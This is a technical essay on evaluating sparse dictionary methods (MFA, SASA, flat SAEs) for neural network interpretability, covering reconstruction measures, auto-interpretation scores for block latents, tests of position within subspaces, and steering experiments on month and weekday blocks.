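MFA, from Shafran and colleagues, is the mixture of factor analyzers from the DINOv3 bit count. It assumes that each activation comes from a single component:

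x = μ_c + W_c z + noise.

Here c is the component, μ_c is its center, the columns of W_c span its subspace and z holds the q coordinates. Under this assumption, block L0 is 1 and coordinate L0 is q. However, the model's reconstructions are weighted averages over all components, so if no weight is exactly zero, block L0 equals the total number of components. The same model can therefore count as maximally sparse or fully dense, depending on whether block L0 is computed from the assumption or from the reconstructions.

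A block L0 of 1 also doesn't make the description shorter. Each input in this test contains four of 128 factors. To represent every combination exactly with a single active component, MFA would need about 10.7 million components, one for each. Identifying the active one would take 23.3 bits, the same as identifying the four factors directly. Reducing block L0 from 4 to 1 therefore leaves the support bits unchanged and requires a much larger dictionary.

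MFA scored low because it had far too few components to represent most of the sums. Fel and colleagues raised the score to 0.88 by choosing several of its subspaces for each input and fitting their coordinates jointly by least squares. They call this a heuristic because it abandons MFA's assumption of a single source. It also solves a new optimization problem for every input, while the block-sparse featurizers compute their codes in a single pass. The higher score shows that MFA had learned useful subspaces, but not how well MFA works as designed.

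### Which reconstruction measure to match

"Equal reconstruction" can mean equal squared error, next-token loss or linear-probe accuracy, and dictionaries that match on one measure may differ on another. In the Mistral comparison, SASA left 58% less variance unexplained than the flat SAE (1.4% versus 3.3%), but its shortfall in CE score was only 17% smaller (4.9 points versus 5.9). Errors of the same size can differ greatly in how much they worsen the network's predictions.

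Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstructions with the same squared error and L0 can preserve different information. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction maps them to (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another maps them to (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1. But if we fit a regularized linear probe to each reconstruction, the first changes the predictions for one target and the second changes them for a different target.

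Deshpande therefore added a second term to SAE training, which compares the predictions of probes fitted to the original activations with those of probes fitted to the reconstructions, averaged over random targets. In three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 Small, the two SAEs differed only in whether they used this term. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with about 31 active. The term reduced the disagreement between probes by 10.6% to 11.4%, while squared error changed by less than half a percent.

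On ordinary web text, the new SAEs changed GPT-2's output probabilities slightly less than the standard ones did. But when GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs' reconstructions. An average over ordinary text can hide a loss on a specific task, so two dictionaries with the same CE score may differ in the behavior they preserve.

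The right measure to match therefore depends on the claim. Squared error is the natural choice for description length because the Gaussian rate uses it to measure distortion. Next-token loss is better for claims about how GPT-2 uses its activations. It also suits the SASA comparison because the block and flat dictionaries had differently scaled inputs, so their training errors aren't directly comparable.

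Refitted probes are most relevant to whether a dictionary preserves the position within a feature, such as which month a token names. But a new probe can compensate for a rotated or rescaled reconstruction, and the rest of the network can't. Deshpande tested only flat SAEs, so his results don't show whether blocks preserve more of this information at equal squared error. Applying his measure to SASA and a TopK SAE with the same squared error would test that.

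## Explaining and scoring latents that are subspaces or curves

A dictionary helps people understand a network only if someone can describe its latents in words. Because there are thousands of latents, researchers usually have a language model write and test the explanations, a process called auto-interpretation. The usual procedure assumes that each latent has one coefficient. A block has several, but researchers can use its norm instead. The resulting score reflects how well an explanation describes whether a feature is present, but not where the activation lies within the block.

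### Auto-interpretation for a flat latent

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record the latent's coefficient at every token.
2. Show a language model passages where the latent is active and ask it what they have in common.
3. Give a judge, usually also a language model, the explanation and some new passages, and ask it to predict which of them activate the latent.
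4. Score the explanation by the share of correct predictions.

Suppose a latent is active on weekday names. Given the explanation "the word Tuesday", the judge would miss most of the passages where the latent is active. Given "words about time", it would wrongly pick passages about months and hours.

The score also depends on what fraction of the test passages activate the latent. If half do, guessing scores 50%. If four of 14 do, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 71%.

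Dalili and Mahdavi used AutoInterp, the version of this procedure in the SAEBench benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They ran it on their main GPT-2 dictionaries, sampling 1,000 latents and using two million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. For SASA, they treated each block as one latent and measured its activity by the norm of its decoded contribution, ‖D_g p_g‖.

| | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
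|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

SASA's explanations therefore led to 23% to 45% more wrong predictions than those of the flat SAEs. The standard deviations across three evaluation seeds were at most half a point, so the choice of latents and passages probably doesn't explain the gap.

Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block is harder to describe because it combines several related values. This is plausible, and it means the flat SAEs had an easier task. If seven flat latents each respond to one weekday, seven short explanations can all score close to 100%, though none includes the fact that the weekdays form a ring. Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who inspects such latents one at a time may miss the structure they share, or see a meaning that isn't there.

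An average over latents also doesn't reflect how many explanations a reader needs. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi looked for latents that were active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens. They found 77 in the published flat SAE and eight in SASA, and someone studying how the model represents months would have to read an explanation for each. The flat SAE is larger and less sparse, so blocks may account for only part of the difference. A fairer test would score together the explanations of all the flat latents that cover a block's feature.

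### What the norm leaves out

Measuring a block's activity by its norm affects which examples the explainer receives. For example, group 1473 in GPT-2 is a block that responds to days, months, years and seasons. Dalili and Mahdavi list the five passages where its norm was highest. All are news-style text, and each contains a weekday name: Monday, Friday, Wednesday, and Tuesday twice.

An explainer that saw only these passages might reasonably write "weekdays in news reports". Suppose the block is active equally often on each of its four categories, and half of the test passages activate it. A judge with this explanation would recognize a quarter of the active passages and reject all the inactive ones, so it would score 62.5%. The block would look hard to interpret even though "references to dates and seasons" might describe it well.

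AutoInterp's explanation of group 1711, the block with separate clusters for sports, championships and awards, has a milder version of this problem. The explanation, "titles and awards related to sports and competitions", fits championships and awards better than sports, and it leaves out the separation between the three.

We could choose examples by direction as well as norm, clustering the block's contributions by direction and showing the explainer a few passages from each cluster. The examples would then be less likely to all come from one region, and SASA's score might rise without any change to the dictionary.

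Another option is to explain each coordinate as if it were a flat latent, but the coordinates depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. One example is the weekday ring, with Monday at angle zero and the other days spaced evenly around it.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second coordinate | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

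An explainer might describe the first coordinate as "Monday and its neighbors versus Thursday and Friday" and the second as "midweek versus the weekend". Rotating the two atoms within their plane would change these contrasts but leave the ring and the reconstruction the same. Whether the explanations mention the weekend would therefore depend on how training happened to orient the atoms.

### Reading presence and position separately

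Fel and colleagues use the norm of a block's code, ‖z_g‖, to measure how strongly the feature is present. To find the position, they collect the block's contributions to the reconstruction, D_g z_g, over all the inputs where it is active. They then compute the principal axes of these contributions and describe each contribution by its coordinates along those axes.

For images, they display both readings as maps. One map shows the norm at each patch in a single color, and it is the only map a flat latent would provide. The other uses the first three principal coordinates to set the amounts of red, green and blue, so patches with similar colors have similar positions in the block. In one block that responds to rabbit faces, the nose and the eyes have different colors.

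Rotating a block's atoms changes neither its contributions nor their principal axes. It can change the plot of group 1473, however, because Dalili and Mahdavi standardized each coordinate to the same variance before finding the principal axes. Suppose a block has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9 and 1. After standardization, both variances are 1, so the first principal axis accounts for half of the total. If we first rotate the atoms by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of 5 and their correlation is 0.8, so the first principal axis accounts for 90% of the standardized variance. The plot's shape therefore depends partly on the axes SASA happened to learn, although rotation can't make separate categories overlap in the full six-dimensional space.

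The sign of each principal axis is arbitrary, and when two axes have equal variance, their orientation within the plane is arbitrary too. This happens with an evenly sampled ring, where small changes in the sample can turn the axes by any angle. Principal axes are useful for drawing a block, but an explanation shouldn't depend on what each axis seems to mean.

Scores for position can also change when a block's coordinates are rotated. Suppose a block has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and predictions from an explanation match the first exactly but explain none of the variance in the second. The R² values are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, the same predictions have an R² of 0.9 on each coordinate, so the average is 0.9. A single R² for the block, computed as one minus the total squared error divided by the total variance, is 0.9 in both cases.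 Distances between contributions are also unaffected by rotation.

Researchers can check position directly when they control the variable that a feature represents. Fel and colleagues rendered a series of 12 three-dimensional models while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They then searched DINOv3's blocks for ones whose contributions varied with the lighting across the whole series. One varied with the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another with the amount of cast shadow. Testing these blocks on new objects would give stronger evidence, because the same series was used to choose them.

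The sunlight block also shows that presence and position can overlap. Its norm followed the measured brightness at every height of the sun, so the norm reflected how bright the scene was as well as whether the block was active. A position score based only on the contribution's direction would discard the brightness information.

### Predicting which member is present

Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether the latents that detect a family of concepts also encode which member of the family is present, such as which weekday. They used the same ten families as in their absorption test. For each family, they selected either the one six-coordinate SASA block or the up to six flat latents that best separated the family from other text. They then trained a linear classifier on the selected coefficients to name the member and tested it on new examples.

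In the main GPT-2 comparison, SASA scored 86.2% and the best flat SAE, BatchTopK, scored 68.9%. SASA's score rose to 94.8% with four blocks, and BatchTopK's rose to 86.7% with up to 24 latents. The gap shrank from 17.3 points to 8.1, which suggests that much of the missing information was in other flat latents.

Rotating a block's atoms doesn't affect the test, because the classifier can rotate its weights to match. But the test puts flat dictionaries at a disadvantage by only considering latents that are active on at least half of the family's examples. If a flat SAE has one latent for each day of the week, those seven latents together identify the day perfectly. But if the days are equally common, each latent is active on only a seventh of the examples, so the rule excludes all seven.

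The results for smaller dictionaries suggest that the rule often mattered. With 12,288 atoms and an L0 of 30, each of the three flat designs had exactly the same accuracy with a limit of six latents as with a limit of 24, probably because none had more than six eligible latents for any family. At an L0 of 240, BatchTopK had no eligible latents for three of the ten families.

The smaller dictionaries also allow a comparison at nearly equal next-token loss, using the same pairing as in the absorption comparison.

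| 12,288 atoms | SASA, L0 = 240 | TopK, L0 = 60 | BatchTopK, L0 = 60 | Matryoshka, L0 = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, up to 6 atoms | 68.0% | 66.1% | 56.0% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy, up to 24 atoms | 87.6% | 67.8% | 60.0% | 76.9% |

With six atoms, SASA's lead over TopK nearly disappears. It remains large with 24 atoms, where the eligibility rule may be lowering the flat SAEs' scores. In the pairing with lower CE scores, SASA with 120 active coordinates reaches 78.2% with six atoms, while flat SAEs with an L0 of 30 reach 48.5% to 52.7%. The test is good evidence that a block which detects a family often identifies the member too, but weaker evidence that flat codes lack this information, because choosing latents by how well they identify members could give a different result.

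The classifier's accuracy also doesn't measure what a reader can learn from an explanation. The classifier learns the position of each weekday from examples the researchers labeled. A reader who knows only that a block represents "names of weekdays" can tell when it should be active, but has only a one-in-seven chance of guessing which day a given set of coordinates stands for.

High accuracy doesn't require a meaningful arrangement either. A linear classifier with an offset can separate any seven points in six dimensions unless they all lie in a lower-dimensional flat space. If each weekday had its own fixed point in a six-coordinate block, the classifier could almost certainly identify all seven even if the points were placed at random. Member prediction therefore measures how much information about the member a linear classifier can extract from the block, not whether anyone can explain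 how the members are arranged.

### How annotators judged MFA

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, came closer to evaluating explanations of position. They trained their method, MFA (the mixture of factor analyzers from the earlier comparisons), on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with a ten-dimensional subspace for each component.

To describe a component, they used 25 passages that it fits well. For each of the ten axes, they collected the 12 passages with the highest coordinates and the 12 with the lowest, and labeled the two ends separately because the sign of an axis is arbitrary. GPT-5-mini assigned the labels, and they compared a sample of these with graduate students' labels. One component covers film and television genres, and its axes separate themes such as fantasy, television series and detective stories.

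The labelers could answer that an axis had no pattern, but they rarely did. This might mean that nearly every axis is meaningful, or that people and language models can find something in common among almost any 12 passages from the same component. Labeling random directions in the same subspace would help distinguish these explanations. As Shafran and colleagues point out, MFA determines the subspace but not the orientation of its axes, so a random direction might be just as easy to label.

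Their second evaluation uses distances within the component, which don't change when the axes are rotated. For a given activation, annotators looked at its nearest neighbors and the points farthest from it. They counted the position as interpretable if the neighbors clearly shared a concept that was absent or much weaker among the distant points.

Shafran and colleagues then computed an interpretability fraction, which is the total length of an activation's interpretable parts divided by the total length of all its parts. It averaged 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for published flat SAEs. This large gap may partly reflect a difference in scoring. For the SAEs, a language model decided whether each active latent's existing description was related to the passage, so a latent needed an accurate written description to count as interpretable. An MFA position needed only neighbors with something in common.

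The fraction also combines presence (a component's center) and position (the offset from that center). If the offset always made up a quarter of the total length, an average of 0.96 would mean that annotators found at least 84% of the offsets interpretable. If it made up only 4%, the average could reach 0.96 even if no offsets were interpretable. Separate figures for centers and offsets would show how well people can interpret positions.

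Some concepts also extend beyond one component. In a sample of 670 components, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbors. For example, separate components for happiness and surprise belong to a larger region of emotions. An explanation of a position within one component would leave out this larger arrangement.

### Testing an explanation of position

A score for written explanations of position could follow the same outline as auto-interpretation:

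1. Record the block's contributions and choose examples spread across them, or at even intervals along a curve.
2. Show a language model the examples in order, or grouped by location, and have it describe how they vary.
3. Give a judge this explanation and some held-out passages, and have it predict where they lie.
4. Compare the predictions with the true positions, using a score that doesn't depend on the block's axes.

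Neither SASA's AutoInterp score nor MFA's interpretability fraction involves a prediction of this kind. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that they often rely on manual inspection to interpret the coordinates within a block, and they leave the search for meaningful coordinates to future work.

The judge could make its predictions by comparing three passages at a time and deciding which of two lies closer to the third. Guessing would score 50%, and the comparison needs only distances. With the explanation "weekdays arranged in a ring in weekly order", a judge should predict that Monday lies closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. A judge given only "weekdays" would have to guess or rely on what it already knows about weekdays.

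The judge, a language model, might correctly guess from prior knowledge that weekdays follow their usual order. It should therefore also make its predictions from an explanation of presence alone, and the improvement over this baseline would measure what the explanation of position adds. Another control would swap in an explanation with the wrong order. If the score didn't fall, the judge would probably not be using the explanation.

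For a curve, the judge could instead put the passages in order. A ring has no natural starting point or direction, so the score should treat two orders as the same if they differ only in those respects. The seven days of the week then have 360 distinct orders around the ring, so a judge is unlikely to guess the right one.

Predicting coordinates is harder because a verbal explanation doesn't determine the axes. The judge would need a few passages with known coordinates as reference points. It could then predict coordinates for the remaining passages, and the score would be the total squared error.

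*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure that could supply evenly spaced examples along a curve. The procedure averages the activations for each value of a concept, such as each day or year, finds a low-dimensional subspace for these averages, and fits a smooth curve through them. This requires labeled values with a known order. For an unlabeled block, researchers would first have to find the curve from the contributions alone, and some blocks may not have one.

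### Charging for longer explanations

A position score should also account for the length of the explanation. Otherwise, an explainer could list every word that activates the block, along with each word's coordinates. A judge could use this list to make accurate predictions, but a reader would learn little about what the block represents.

One approach is to count the explanation's bits, as with the dictionary. A 40-token explanation takes 624 bits if each token takes 15.6 bits, enough to pick any entry from GPT-2's vocabulary. If a judge with access to the text can use the explanation to narrow a position to a seventh of the ring, it saves log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits each time the block is active. After about 220 active tokens, it would have saved as many bits as it takes. The average GPT-2 block is active on far more training tokens than that, so even a very long explanation would add almost nothing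 to the total description length.

The bit count spreads an explanation's length over the whole dataset, so it does little to discourage long explanations. But a person has to read the entire explanation to understand even one activation. A word limit would represent this effort better, and researchers could report the score at several limits. They could also give both dictionaries the same total number of words, for example 60 words for one block and ten words for each of six flat latents that cover the same feature.

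Holding out members of a family would also expose explanations that work as lookup tables. If the explainer never sees a passage about Thursday, it can't list Thursday's coordinates, but a judge can still place Thursday between Wednesday and Friday if the explanation describes the weekly order. The presence-only baseline would again be necessary, since the judge may already know that order.

### Steering along a block

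Even an accurate explanation could describe structure that the network doesn't use. Researchers can test this by steering, which means changing an activation and observing how the network's output changes. Dalili and Mahdavi ran this test on the blocks for months and weekdays in Mistral-7B. They chose the blocks whose norms best separated month and weekday names from other text.

To add a concept, they averaged the block's contributions over month or weekday names in one set of sentences. They then added this average vector to the activation of an unrelated noun in different sentences, as in "The report is due in lamp. The report is due in". The table shows the total probability the model gave to all month names, or to all weekday names, as the next word. Double strength means adding twice the average vector. The control vectors had the same length as the selected block's vector.

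| | Months | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Selected block | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| Selected block, double strength | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| Next-best block for the same concept, double strength | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| Block for the other concept, double strength | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Random direction, double strength | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The effect also appeared in sentences written for weekdays, where adding the month vector at double strength raised the probability of month names from 0.6% to 56.8%. Removing the weekday block lowered the probability of another weekday name from 90.0% to 45.2%, close to the earlier result for months. Together with the controls, these results are strong evidence that each block affects whether the model produces the kind of word it represents.

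The measured probability combines all months or all weekdays, so these results are not evidence about position. Averaging also removes most of the information that distinguishes one month from another. If the months were evenly spaced around a ring centered on the origin, their average contribution would be zero, leaving nothing to add. The steering vector works because the months share a component in addition to their separate positions.

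The MAxBench results also suggest that this shared component matters a lot. Appapogu and colleagues compared ten ways of locating a concept in four language models, using six concepts such as animals, countries and days. They drew points at random from each subspace or along each curve and moved the model's activation towards them. They then scored the text that followed on exclusivity (whether it is about the intended concept) and completeness (whether the samples together cover the concept's full range).

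Subspaces shifted to the concept's average activation steered more reliably and covered more of the concept than subspaces through the origin. Most of this advantage came from the shift rather than the choice of directions within the subspace, so good steering results can depend more on reaching the right region than on choosing the right directions within it. Curves did about as well as the best methods for the ordered concepts where they could be used, but no method consistently did better than prompting the model.

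Completeness is closer to a test of position than the SASA experiments are, since sampling only one part of a concept would lower it. But a method could produce all seven weekdays and still put them in the wrong places, so a test of an explanation also has to check that each point produces the value the explanation predicts.

Some evidence suggests that networks use position. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. Shafran and colleagues found that position within an MFA component matters for some tasks but not others. On Gemma-2-2B, using only the components' centers barely affected how well they could locate and change a city's country, language or continent, but it lowered the score from 80% to 39% for the variable that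 tracks where the correct answer appears in a multiple-choice question.

Fel and colleagues steered within individual blocks of SDXL, an image generator. For a block that represents pretzels, they held the block's contribution at different points while the model generated images, and this produced different kinds of pretzel. For other blocks, including ones for hats and coffee, they fitted a grid to the contributions and generated an image at each grid point. Neighboring points gave similar images, but the grid's axes had no clear meaning.

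Researchers could use these image grids to test written explanations directly. An explainer could describe how the images vary across part of the grid, and a judge could use that description to match new images to the points that produced them. For language models, the equivalent would be to move a month block's contribution from May's position to June's and measure the probability of "June" rather than of all months together.
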